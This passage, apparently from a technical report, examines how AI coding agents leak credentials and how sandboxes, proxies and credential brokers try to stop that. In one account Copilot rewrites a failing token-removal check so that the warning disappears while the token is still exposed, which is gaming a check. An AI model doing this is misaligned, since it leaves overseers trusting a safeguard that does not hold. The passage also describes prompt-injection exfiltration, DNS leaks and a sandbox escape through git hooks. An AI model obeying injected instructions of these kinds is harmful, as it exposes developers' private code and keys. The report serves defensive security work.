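GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, a summary of the same research, lists the most common types of working secret. Google API keys made up 19.2% and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases 14%. Keys for three web search and retrieval services, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, made up 34%. A stolen search key mostly costs its owner money, but a stolen connection string may let a stranger read or change a company's data.

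The figure of 2,117 is more reliable because GitGuardian tested those secrets, but it is probably too low. A service may offer no safe way to test a key, and an outsider can't test the password of a database that accepts connections only from inside a company. The figure of 24,008 depends on which files GitGuardian counted as MCP-related, which its description of its methods doesn't explain. GitGuardian also doesn't report how many configuration files had no secrets, so nobody can calculate from its figures how often developers make this mistake.

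GitGuardian partly blames setup guides. The official instructions for popular MCP servers show keys as command-line arguments or as values in a JSON file that developers then commit, and Postgres examples include a full connection string with a password.

GitGuardian also reports that commits listing Claude Code as a co-author had a leak rate of 3.2% over 2025, against 1.5% for all public commits. But the monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest monthly rate, so the two figures must have been counted differently.

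By December, Claude Code's leak rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000 commits, about the same as for human developers. Its commits were also about twice as long as theirs for much of the year, so each had more room for a secret. GitGuardian's data therefore don't show that Claude Code still leaks secrets twice as often as people do.

### Commands that Claude Code saved

Configuration files contain keys that developers put there themselves. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that Claude Code had also been saving secrets in a settings file as a side effect of its permission system.

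Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code records the approval in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. The record can be the whole command, verbatim. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Claude to look at a test database. Claude copies the password from the project's configuration into the command. When the developer approves the command, the password is saved in the settings file as well.

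A command that refers to an environment variable by name avoids this problem, because Claude Code saves the name, not the value. In this respect, a password in the environment is safer than one typed into a command.

Secrets become more common as approvals accumulate in a file. Cornelißen reports that Apiiro found a secret in about one in ten files larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to Claude Code rather than the model. Of the 16 coding agents it compared, only Claude Code saved full commands to a project file by default.

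Press reports gave different totals for the leak. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) has 1,122 in its headline, while Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, uses the larger number. Both are correct, because they count different things. The breakdown of Apiiro's results in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) makes this clear:

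| Number | What Apiiro counted |
|---|---|
| 104,185 | Public copies of `settings.local.json` |
| 1,122 | Copies that contained at least one secret |
| 1,379 | Different secrets in those copies |
| 1,160 | Further secrets, in older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved agent conversations |
| 2,539 | All secrets, from 1,994 repositories |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports "1,122 secrets" in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, but 1,122 is the number of files. Those files contained 1,379 secrets, so the correct total is 2,539.

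Apiiro counted a value as real if it matched a provider's key format, or if it was a password or token found with the address of a public server. It did not try any of the secrets, and some of the 2,539 have surely expired, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Database passwords were the largest group, with 379. The current files also held 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service.

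Lakera, an AI security company, had found the same file in npm packages several months earlier. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of about 46,500 packages included it, and that 33 of those files contained live credentials. That is about one in 13, a far higher rate than the one in 93 that Apiiro found on GitHub, though the two companies used different samples and tests for what counts as a secret.

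### Who put the file into the repositories

To keep the file private, Claude Code adds its name to the developer's personal git ignore list when it creates the file inside a git repository, as IT Post explains. That list stays on the developer's computer, so it has no effect on a colleague's clone. It also has no effect on files that have already been committed, and npm doesn't use it when selecting files for a package. An entry in the project's own `.gitignore` file would be copied with the project, but Claude Code does not add one.

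Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a Hacker News reply from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic. He said that Claude Code had not previously removed secrets from saved commands and that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He also argued that the file is "meant to stay local" and that, because Claude Code tells git to ignore it, people must have created and committed the public copies by hand.

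Apiiro's data make that last point doubtful. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file. Apiiro concludes that Claude itself often commits the file. Claude may not have been the first to add it, since git tracks later changes to a file once anyone has committed it. But in about half of the repositories, Claude took part in publishing a file that Anthropic intended to stay private.

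One of the two safeguards Cherny recommended was auto mode, in which Claude Code decides on most permissions without asking and so has fewer approvals to save. When a reader pointed out that auto mode still asks about some sensitive commands and could save those too, Cherny replied "good catch". He mentioned basic secret scanning inside Claude Code as another possible fix, but gave no date.

The other safeguard was the secret scanning that GitHub and similar sites offer. Scanning would help, but probably less than Cherny implies. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. gitleaks found secrets in 564 and TruffleHog in 643, but neither found the secrets in 215, almost a fifth of the files. Scanners are good at recognising keys with a fixed format, but a database password in the middle of a command can look like any other word.

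A user had also reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, but a bot closed the report the following January because nobody had commented for 60 days. According to Apiiro, users filed three more reports, and Anthropic replied to none of them.

### Codex's shell snapshots

Codex has also copied secrets to disk through snapshots of the user's shell. It can save the shell's settings and exported variables in a snapshot, then load that before later commands instead of rerunning the startup scripts. In July 2026, users reported that Codex was writing the values of exported variables to disk in these snapshots. A GitHub token that a developer had exported but never saved could therefore have ended up in a file.

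On Linux, the user's other programs could already read such a token from a running process's environment. The snapshot makes the exposure last longer, because a file can outlive the process and backup software may copy it. A snapshot could also restore variables that environment filtering had removed, as a login shell can.

An update that changes what Codex saves may not delete old snapshots, and it can't delete copies in backups. A developer who exported keys while using the feature can search for them in Codex's folder in her home directory. If she finds a key in a file that a backup service or another person could have read, she should replace the key.

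### What the copies mean for rotation

In late 2025, the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm stole data from thousands of computers and published it. GitGuardian scanned the data from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, editor settings, build output and tool caches. Most of the machines were build runners, so the average for a developer's laptop may be different. GitGuardian believes the true number of secrets is higher, because the worm did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

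Revoking the key makes all of these copies useless, including leaked ones the developer never finds. Before she revokes it, she has to replace every copy that a program still uses, or that program will stop working. For the documentation server, this means changing the configuration file and restarting the server. A colleague who copied the key into his own settings has to do the same. GitGuardian says that many teams leave leaked keys in place because they fear breaking something, and such keys can remain valid for years.

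Deleting the leaked file is easy, but it can leave copies of the secrets exposed. Git keeps old versions, and Apiiro found 734 secrets that existed only in the history of the settings file. It also found 211 forks that held the same secrets as the original repositories, whose owners can't delete files from someone else's fork. Half of the affected repositories had exposed the file for at least 217 days, long enough for someone to copy it.

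Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every key the file has ever contained, then stop git from tracking the file and add it to the project's `.gitignore`. In Claude Code, the saved approval contains the old password, so it no longer matches once the password changes. Claude may then propose the same command with the new password, and if the developer again chooses "don't ask again", the new password is saved in the file too. The developer can avoid this by having the command read the password from a variable or a protected file.

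## GitHub Agentic Workflows: moving tokens out of the agent's container

The surest way to keep a key out of an agent's files, logs and environment is to never give the agent the key. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents in GitHub Actions, tries to do this. A maintainer writes a file containing plain-language instructions and settings, such as permissions and a list of allowed websites. According to GitHub, a compiler turns this file into an Actions workflow that runs Copilot, Claude Code, Codex or another agent.

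The design responds to a weakness in ordinary Actions jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published on 9 March 2026, explains that all parts of a job run on one virtual machine and trust each other. Every process on the machine can see the environment variables and configuration files that hold keys for the language model and MCP servers. Sharing tools and files is useful in fixed automation, but an agent that follows injected instructions could search the files, the logs and `/proc` for credentials, then upload them or hide them in a public comment. Five weeks after *Under the hood* appeared, Guan published an attack that took credentials from GitHub's own Copilot agent in much the same way.

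GitHub wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". The design achieves this for the model provider's key, but not always for the job's GitHub token.

### Four parts

| Part | What it does | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | Runs the agent and its commands | Placeholders, and in some setups a GitHub token |
| Firewall | Lets traffic out only to permitted sites | None |
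| MCP gateway | Starts MCP servers and passes the agent's calls to them | Credentials for the MCP servers |
| API proxy | Passes the agent's requests to the language model | The model provider's key |

Each part runs in its own container, with its own network connection and `/proc`, so the agent can't open the `environ` files of the gateway or the API proxy.

**The firewall** sends the agent's web traffic through Squid, a proxy program that checks each destination against the maintainer's list. The setup program drops its permission to change the network rules before it starts the agent, so the agent can't remove them. In its list of threats, GitHub acknowledges that an agent could still send data out by encoding it in the names it looks up through DNS, the internet's address directory.

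**The MCP gateway** starts each MCP server in a separate container. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the servers still receive their secrets as environment variables. But a process list made in the agent's container, like the one in Guan's attack on Copilot, would not include the MCP servers.

The gateway also filters what the agent reads. By default, on public repositories, it passes on only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public can't work under this rule, so its maintainer has to turn the filter off.

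### One request to the model

Suppose a workflow runs Claude Code. Before the agent starts, the setup program reads the Anthropic API key from the runner's environment and passes it only to the API proxy. The agent's container instead receives the proxy's address, in a variable that Claude Code already recognises, so nobody has to modify the agent. GitHub's *Authentication Architecture* then describes this route:

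1. Claude Code sends its request to the API proxy over a private network. At this point the request contains no real key, only a placeholder at most.
2. The API proxy deletes any credentials in the request and adds the real key from its own environment.
3. The API proxy opens an encrypted connection to Anthropic through Squid. Squid checks that Anthropic's address is on the list, but it does not need the key and has no copy of it.
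4. Anthropic checks the key and sends its answer back by the same route. The agent gets the answer without the key.

The second step also protects the maintainer's data. Without it, an attacker could get the agent to use the attacker's own Anthropic key to send private code to the attacker's account, at an address that the firewall allows.

The API proxy has a separate port for each provider, because providers expect the key in different parts of the request. For some providers it can also sign in with short-lived tokens, which removes the need for a stored key.

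This arrangement would have stopped Microsoft's attack on Claude Code's Read tool. The tool could still open `/proc/self/environ`, but the file would contain an address and perhaps a placeholder instead of a token.

Moving tokens out of the agent's container protects less against malicious code that runs outside that container. A maintainer can add steps that install tools or packages on the runner before the agent starts, and those steps share the machine with the setup program that reads the key. If a malicious package kept running in the background, it could search the runner's memory as the tj-actions code did, and the containers would not stop it.

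### The runner's files inside the container

A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the project's files, and Actions already has standard steps that install such tools on the runner. A bare container would have hidden more from the agent, but GitHub would have had to duplicate those steps inside it and open the firewall to every site the tools come from.

GitHub instead makes the runner's own files visible to the agent. According to *Under the hood*, GitHub mounts the runner's file system read-only at `/host` and covers selected folders with empty ones. It then starts the agent with `chroot`, which makes the agent treat `/host` as the top of the file system. The agent finds Python or Node.js in the usual place and can't alter the installed copy.

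The drawback is that GitHub has to know which files to hide. An earlier step that logs in to a package registry may leave a token in the home folder, and the agent can read it unless the file is hidden. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* also lists the home folder, the project folder and `/tmp` as writable.

The setup program writes a settings file for the containers under `/tmp`. The file contains their environment variables in plain text, including the API proxy's key. GitHub has to hide this file from the agent, or the agent could read the key from it.

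GitHub's advice on environment variables is inconsistent. *Sandbox Configuration* states that the firewall uses the `--env-all` option to pass all of the runner's environment variables to the agent's container. But in its guide to the firewall, GitHub warns maintainers never to use that option in automated builds. When the API proxy is on, the firewall leaves out the model keys, which it recognises by name. A maintainer who sets a secret for the whole workflow under a custom name may therefore expose it to the agent, as GitHub's *Authentication* acknowledges.

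GitHub also hides the Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker. An agent with access to it could use it to read the API proxy's settings, which include the key. Without the socket, the agent can't run tests that start containers, such as those that need a temporary database. A maintainer can restore access, but doing so gives up much of the protection. Docker offers an alternative that runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own copy of Docker.

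### The one-shot token library

In some setups, the agent's container still receives the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` for MCP servers that run there. GitHub tries to protect this token with a small library that it loads into programs in the container.

The library replaces `getenv`, the standard function that programs usually call to read an environment variable. The first time a program reads a protected token, the library returns the value, keeps a private copy and deletes the variable. Child processes started after that do not inherit the token. In the first version, a second read by the same program returned nothing, hence the name "one-shot". Later versions return the private copy.

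The library has gaps besides `/proc`. Some programs carry their own copy of the standard functions and never call the replacement. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, would not start child processes that would inherit the setting that loads the library, so GitHub made the library delete the setting once it has loaded. As a result, a child process that starts before its parent first reads the token can inherit the token without the library.

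The starting environment is a harder problem, because a deleted variable normally stays readable in `/proc/PID/environ`.

GitHub's developers saw this happen in February 2026. GitHub's *Verify token removal from /proc/self/environ and /proc/self/task/\*/environ after unsetenv* (2026) describes a check they added to confirm that the token was gone. In a test run, the check warned that `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN` was still in the process's `environ` file and in those of 11 of its threads.

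A developer asked Copilot to find out why the warning appeared. Copilot's explanation was that the container was showing the host's `/proc`, and it rewrote the check to look at the program's current list of variables. A deleted variable is not in that list, so the warning went away, but the token was still readable. The explanation was almost certainly wrong, because the container has its own `/proc` and the kernel's normal behaviour accounts for the warning.

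The developer merged the change the same day. An automated review, also by Copilot, then pointed out that an attacker could still find the old value in `/proc`. In June, GitHub's guide to the firewall still described the library as removing tokens from that file.

### The tests of April 2026

GitHub runs an automated agent called Secret Digger that searches for secrets from inside the agent's container. In April 2026, Secret Digger used Codex to test how well the container separates its processes and filed several reports on the project's issue page.

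| What Secret Digger tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the starting environment of another process of the same user | Worked |
| Read a made-up variable after its process had deleted it | Worked |
| Find the variable in a process that started with a clean environment | Not there |
| Read another process's memory | Refused |
| Take over another process's open files | Refused |
| Read the starting environment of process 1, which runs as another user | Refused |
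| Read the starting environment of a process that had made itself non-dumpable | Refused |

The first three results come from GitHub issue 1754, *Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like pre-exec environment material*. GitHub issue 1787 repeats the first result and adds the tests on memory and open files. The result for process 1 is in GitHub's *Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like workflow variable across process boundary*, and another report covers the non-dumpable process.

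This happens because the kernel's rules can protect a process's memory and open files more strictly than its starting environment. Running processes only briefly doesn't help either. In one set of 30 trials with such processes, Secret Digger found the made-up variable every time.

The tests did not expose a credential. Secret Digger recorded only the name of the variable it found in several processes, `AWF_ONE_SHOT_TOKENS`, and the length of its value, 160 characters. The reports call the variable "token-like", presumably because of its name. But GitHub's *feat* (2026), which introduced the variable, shows that it holds a list of the variable names the library should protect. The library's 11 default names, joined by commas, come to 159 characters, so the value was very probably such a list.

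Neither issue mentions a search for `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the other processes, so they don't show whether a real token was readable during those runs. But the result with the made-up variable means that any token in a process's starting environment would have been readable, even after the process deleted it.

GitHub lists several possible fixes from Secret Digger. One is to run trusted and untrusted programs as different users, which would work. GitHub instead adopted another, mounting `/proc` with `hidepid` set to 2, which would not work because that option doesn't restrict a user's access to their own processes.

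GitHub uses `hidepid` because process 1, which starts the agent, may hold tokens for a few seconds before deleting them. According to its guide, an agent could otherwise read the tokens in that time. GitHub seems to misunderstand the danger. Process 1 runs as another user, so the kernel would block the agent from reading the tokens even without `hidepid`, as Secret Digger had found. Process 1 deletes the tokens with an ordinary shell command, which probably leaves their text in its `environ` file for as long as it runs, so their protection comes from the separate user rather than the deletion.

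The library could probably close the same-user gap itself, because it already runs inside each program it protects. It could overwrite the token's original text, or it could make the process non-dumpable, which stopped Secret Digger in the last test.

A stolen `GITHUB_TOKEN` would be less useful to a thief here than in most Actions jobs. The agent's job normally has only read permissions, and the token stops working when the job ends. A thief could still use it to copy the code from a private repository. GitHub recommends that workflows use the job's token to pay for Copilot, so a thief might also be able to make Copilot requests at the organisation's expense.

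### Staged writes

An agent with no secrets can still cause trouble, for example by filling a project with pointless issues. GitHub therefore separates proposing a change from making it.

Suppose an agent investigates a bug and needs to open a pull request. Its job can read the repository but can't write to it, so the agent calls a tool that saves the request and the proposed code in a file. When the agent finishes, GitHub removes known secrets from the file. A second AI agent, also without write permission, then checks the file for leaked credentials and malicious code. It can only pass or reject the file as a whole. If the file passes, a later job with write permission opens the pull request.

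The later jobs have limited permissions too. For example, a job that posts comments can write to issues but not to the code. By default, each run can create at most one issue, one comment and one pull request, and add up to three labels, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. A maintainer can list the labels the agent may use. She gets the division of work that suits an issue-sorting agent without writing the second program herself.

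A code change is harder to check automatically, so a maintainer can require a person's approval before the write jobs start. The reviewer then sees the change before it becomes public, unlike in the Copilot attack, but someone has to be available for every run.

The automatic checks can fail. GitHub removes a secret only where the text matches it exactly, so it would have missed the altered key in Microsoft's attack. The reviewing agent reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so the attacker can try to mislead it too. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it reviews. These failures matter less when the first agent has no key to leak, and the limits on the number and type of changes still apply.

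Maintainers can also bypass the system by giving the agent's job write permission or adding jobs of their own. GitHub warns that such jobs don't get all of these protections.

### Other code in the agent's container

The API proxy can't distinguish the agent from other programs in the same container, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns maintainers not to rely on it to do so. Suppose Claude Code runs a project's tests, and one of the packages they load is malicious. The package can find the proxy's address in its environment and send its own requests, and the proxy will add the real key to them.

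This is still much better than a stolen key. The package can't take the key and use it elsewhere, and its access ends with the job, which is limited to 20 minutes by default. Until then, the package could run up charges on the maintainer's account. The proxy records the requests it receives, so the maintainer could discover the misuse afterwards.

GitHub could not fix this just by giving the agent a password for the proxy. If the password were in the agent's starting environment, the package could read it there, as the April tests showed. The tests would have to run as another user, or in a container that has no route to the proxy.

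Moving a token to another container also doesn't change what the token permits. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma disclosed on 6 July 2026. Noma's researchers misled an agent by writing a public issue. The agent's workflow could read the owner's other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. Such an attack works even if the agent never sees a token, because the gateway reads the private code for it and a later job posts the comment. A workflow can read other private repositories only if its maintainer supplies a token that allows it.

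## Credential brokers: the Corvic test and Docker Sandboxes

GitHub's API proxy is a credential broker that keeps the model provider's key outside the agent's container. Developers can use the same arrangement on their own computers and for other tokens. Docker builds a broker into Docker Sandboxes, its product for running coding agents. In September 2026, researchers at Corvic AI tested their company's own broker and found no key that code in the sandbox could read. However, code can still use a key through the broker without being able to read it.

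### One request through Docker's broker

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The agent can become root inside the microVM but can't see the processes on the host, the developer's computer. The broker is a proxy that runs on the host.

Suppose the developer wants her agent to open a pull request on GitHub. Instead of exporting her token in a terminal, she saves it once in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. Docker's *Architecture* describes the path of a request:

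1. A program in the microVM, such as GitHub's command-line tool, prepares a request to `api.github.com`. It puts a placeholder, for example "proxy-managed", where the token would go.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination.
4. The proxy looks up the credential for that destination on the host.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
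6. GitHub's answer returns through the proxy to the agent. The token stays on the host.

Docker's *Manage credentials* lists six domains, including `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`, and the proxy will add a GitHub token only to requests sent to those domains. If the agent sends the placeholder to any other site, that site gets only the placeholder. Restricting a credential to named domains is called host binding.

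An attacker inside the microVM therefore gains little from `/proc`. A malicious package could become root, open every `environ` file and search the agent's memory, as the tj-actions code searched the worker's memory on GitHub's runners, but it would find placeholders. In June 2026 DZone published a user's test in which an agent worked on a broken Kubernetes deployment for five minutes and called Anthropic's API dozens of times. A search of the agent's environment for words such as "token" and "api_key" found nothing. This was one session and a simple search, but the result fits Docker's description.

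The broker also makes rotation easier. When the developer saves a new token, running sandboxes use it without a restart. If the proxy fetches the token from a password manager, it reuses its copy for 55 minutes by default, so a change there can take that long to take effect.

This protection covers only the keys that the developer gives the broker. A sandbox usually shares the developer's project folder with the agent, which can read any `.env` file there. Docker's clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the project to edit, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can still read the original folder, including files that git ignores.

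Without clone mode, the shared folder is also a way out of the microVM. The agent could edit a git hook, a script that git runs automatically at certain points, such as after a commit. The next time the developer commits on the host, the script runs under her account and can look for keys directly. Docker recommends checking such files after each session.

### How the proxy inserts the key

For services that Docker has built-in support for, the proxy writes the token into the request's authentication header (a labelled field at the start of a web request), whatever the program put there. So any program in the microVM that sends an encrypted request to GitHub's API probably does so as the developer, even if it never tried to log in. The placeholder is needed only because some agents won't start without a key.

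For other services, the developer can register a custom secret. The sandbox receives a random placeholder in an environment variable, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret in requests to a named host. According to the August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in the request. By December, it did so only in certain headers, either a default set or ones the developer had named.

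The older rule was risky with any service that publishes what users send. An agent influenced by an attacker could have put the placeholder in the text of a public comment, and the proxy would have published the real key. The newer rule prevents this, but it excludes services that expect the key somewhere else, such as in the web address.

A service can also send a key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy masks custom secrets in responses, including some encoded forms, but Docker says the proxy can't recognise every transformation. According to its documentation, *Credential proxy*, the open-source broker Varlock also masks responses but does not check compressed ones, and the program that makes the request can ask for compression. Varlock therefore advises users to bind a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it.

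### Changing encrypted traffic

HTTPS is supposed to stop anyone between a program and a website from reading or altering their traffic. Before a program sends anything, it checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that the site controls its domain name. The program accepts certificates from a list of organisations called certificate authorities.

Docker adds its own certificate authority to the list the sandbox trusts. When a program in the sandbox connects to `api.github.com`, the proxy answers with a certificate for that name, signed by Docker's authority, and the program accepts it. The proxy can then decrypt the request, insert the token and send it to the real GitHub over a second encrypted connection. Docker's *Network policies* describes the proxy as a man-in-the-middle, a term that usually refers to an attack, though here the developer has agreed to the interception.

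She has to trust the proxy, because it can read everything that passes through these connections, including her source code and the agent's conversation with its model. The proxy also has to check GitHub's certificate, because the program in the sandbox no longer can. Varlock, for example, adds a secret only after verifying the server's certificate against the public certificate authorities.

The authority's private key also needs protection, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to programs that trust the authority. Docker gives a similar warning about companies adding such certificates to their containers. Cloudflare (2026) reduces the danger in its sandboxes by creating a new authority for each one and keeping the private key outside it. Someone who stole a key could deceive only the programs in that sandbox.

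A broker's protection also depends on where it runs. Varlock normally runs on the same machine and under the same user as the agent. Varlock warns that a determined agent could start a process that the proxy doesn't monitor and get the secrets from their source, and it recommends adding a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

### Two checks in NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, also uses placeholders and a proxy, but it checks more before it inserts a key. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, a request has to pass two independent checks:

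- The network policy must allow both the destination and the program that makes the request.
- The credential's own settings must include the request's host, port and path.

The developer can therefore restrict a key to one part of an API, or let GitHub's command-line tool contact GitHub while blocking other programs. If the network policy allows a request but the credential's settings do not, OpenShell rejects the request instead of forwarding the placeholder.

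OpenShell offers an internal address, `inference.local`, for requests to the language model. As NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* explains, the router behind it handles credentials much as GitHub's API proxy does and accepts only certain types of request, such as chat messages. Code in the sandbox could still run up a bill, but it couldn't use the model key for the provider's other functions.

### The Corvic experiment

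In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether code in a sandbox could obtain a key held by the company's own credential broker, Corvic Security Vault. For each outside service, the Vault keeps a record called a connector, which contains the service's address, its key and the header that should carry the key. Code in the sandbox gets only the connector's identifier.

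On 27 September 2026 the researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub. They used 16 probes in seven areas and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Five probes tested whether the Vault added a key only for the right host, and one tested whether an authorised request worked. There were two probes for each of the other five areas: the process environment, files, disclosure to other sites, visibility of the key to the calling code, and cloud metadata services, from which programs on a cloud machine can often obtain credentials.

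A sandbox with no network connection would never leak a key, so the researchers needed a positive control. Their code sent GitHub a request, without a token, for the name of the account it was using. GitHub returned an account name, so the Vault must have added a token.

As negative controls, the code sent requests to three echo services, which reply with a copy of whatever they receive, and the copies contained no credential. The code also contacted OpenAI, for which it had no connector, and OpenAI replied that authentication was missing. The Vault therefore did not send GitHub's token to every site the code contacted.

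All 16 probes had the expected outcome. The code could read `/proc/self/environ`, the file from which Microsoft's researchers obtained an Anthropic key in their attack on Claude Code, but a search of its 634 bytes found no secrets. None of 12 common credential files existed, and requests to the Amazon and Google metadata services timed out.

The FRED connector failed because the Vault was set to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the URL. FRED returned a missing-key error, and nothing leaked. The researchers reported the failure, but it did not lower the perfect security score because they scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure.

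FRED's failure weakens the result for `/proc/self/environ`, though. The researchers list that file only among the probes for the FRED experiment, and they searched for secrets by suspicious variable names and common token prefixes. A FRED key is a string of 32 lowercase letters and digits with no prefix, so the search could have missed one in a variable whose name didn't look suspicious. A dummy key with a known value would have allowed an exact search. The GitHub experiment is better evidence, because GitHub's tokens have recognisable prefixes and a search of the environment found none.

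The sample was also small, with no repeated trials and only one working connector. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects from an approved site to another site, which matter because a poorly designed broker might forward the key. They also did not test an approved site controlled by an attacker, or verify how the Vault encrypts its keys and separates its customers.

Ordinary code, rather than an agent, ran the probes, so the experiment did not test how an agent with a working connector responds to prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues consider an established prompt injection benchmark the most valuable next test.

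### The confused deputy

An attacker who controls the agent may not need to see its token. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In his account, Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, where it had permission to write because it saved usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named a file of billing information in that directory. According to *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), the user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and overwrote it.

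*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy by four conditions:

- The user lacks a certain privilege.
- The deputy, here the compiler, has it.
- The user sends the deputy a request.
- The deputy uses the privilege as a result.

No one has to steal a password, and the deputy can work exactly as its programmers intended.

A coding agent with a broker can meet all four conditions. Suppose a stranger who has no access to a private file writes an issue containing hidden instructions to publish it. The agent has access to the file and can make requests to GitHub through the broker. If the agent follows the instructions, the broker receives an ordinary request to an approved domain and adds the developer's token. GitHub accepts the request because the token is valid.

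Hardy wrote that the compiler served two masters. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an agent's masters are the person who installed it and whichever outside document or tool description it read last. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions also depend on probabilities and the wording of its input, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, received an explicit file name, which its programmers could have checked.

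Host binding does not prevent this. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to contact GitHub. Reading documentation, cloning a repository and posting the contents of a `.env` file in a public gist (a shared text snippet) all look the same at the domain level. The broker makes posting the gist easier because it supplies the login that GitHub requires.

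SSH keys have the same weakness. By default, Docker gives the sandbox access to the developer's SSH agent, a program on the host that signs data with her keys. The keys never leave the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature and might use it to log in to a server or sign a commit in her name.

Hardy's solution was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which he did not have. This is hard to apply to an agent, because the developer's instructions and the stranger's text end up in the same context. A broker can't distinguish agent requests caused by the developer's instructions from those caused by the stranger's text.

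A broker can, however, limit what the agent may request. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) replace free-form requests with narrowly defined actions. The agent fills in the permitted fields, and the broker checks them and carries out the action with the key. An agent allowed only to comment on one project could not create a gist, but it could still post a private file as a comment unless the broker also checked the text. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype and planned an evaluation but report no results. Someone also has to define every action the agent will need.

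### What brokering changes

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without a vault like theirs. They scored each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two scores.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
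| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They rank the threats roughly by priority, so a drop from 25 to 4 does not mean the risk is six times smaller.

The largest drop was for secrets pasted into prompts, and it also depends on how people behave. A vault gives users a better place to keep a key but doesn't stop them from pasting it into a chat. The researchers separately recommend software that detects and blocks pasted keys.

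The over-privileged connector has the highest remaining score, 15, which is reasonable because a token that can delete repositories can still do so when a broker sends it. The score of 12 for prompt injection is harder to assess because the experiment did not test prompt injection. It may be too low for an agent with a powerful token, since a vault only prevents the attacker from stealing the token.

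### Where placeholders fail

A placeholder works if a program only copies its key into a web request, but some programs do more with the key, and some do not use web requests.

| Case | Why the placeholder fails | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Slack's software library | It checks the token's prefix before it contacts Slack | A placeholder with the right prefix |
| Amazon's cloud services | The program signs each request with the secret and never sends the secret itself | The broker signs the request again, as OpenShell does |
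| A program that accepts only one particular certificate | It rejects the proxy's certificate | Bypass the proxy, which then can't add a key |
| A database that does not use HTTP | Docker's proxy forwards the connection but adds no password | Give the program the real password |

PostgreSQL connection strings were among the most common working secrets that GitGuardian found in public MCP configuration files, and a proxy like Docker's can't insert them. WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions, are also difficult. Varlock doesn't support them for hosts that receive a secret, while OpenShell can replace placeholders in WebSocket text messages if the developer turns this on.

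In May 2026, laitingsheng's *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough* proposed a general way around these problems for OpenShell. The developer would mark certain credentials, and OpenShell would put their real values into the agent's environment. This would help with format checks, signing and connections the proxy can't alter. But those credentials would lose the broker's protection, so another program running as the same user could again read them through `/proc`.

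### All the keys in one place

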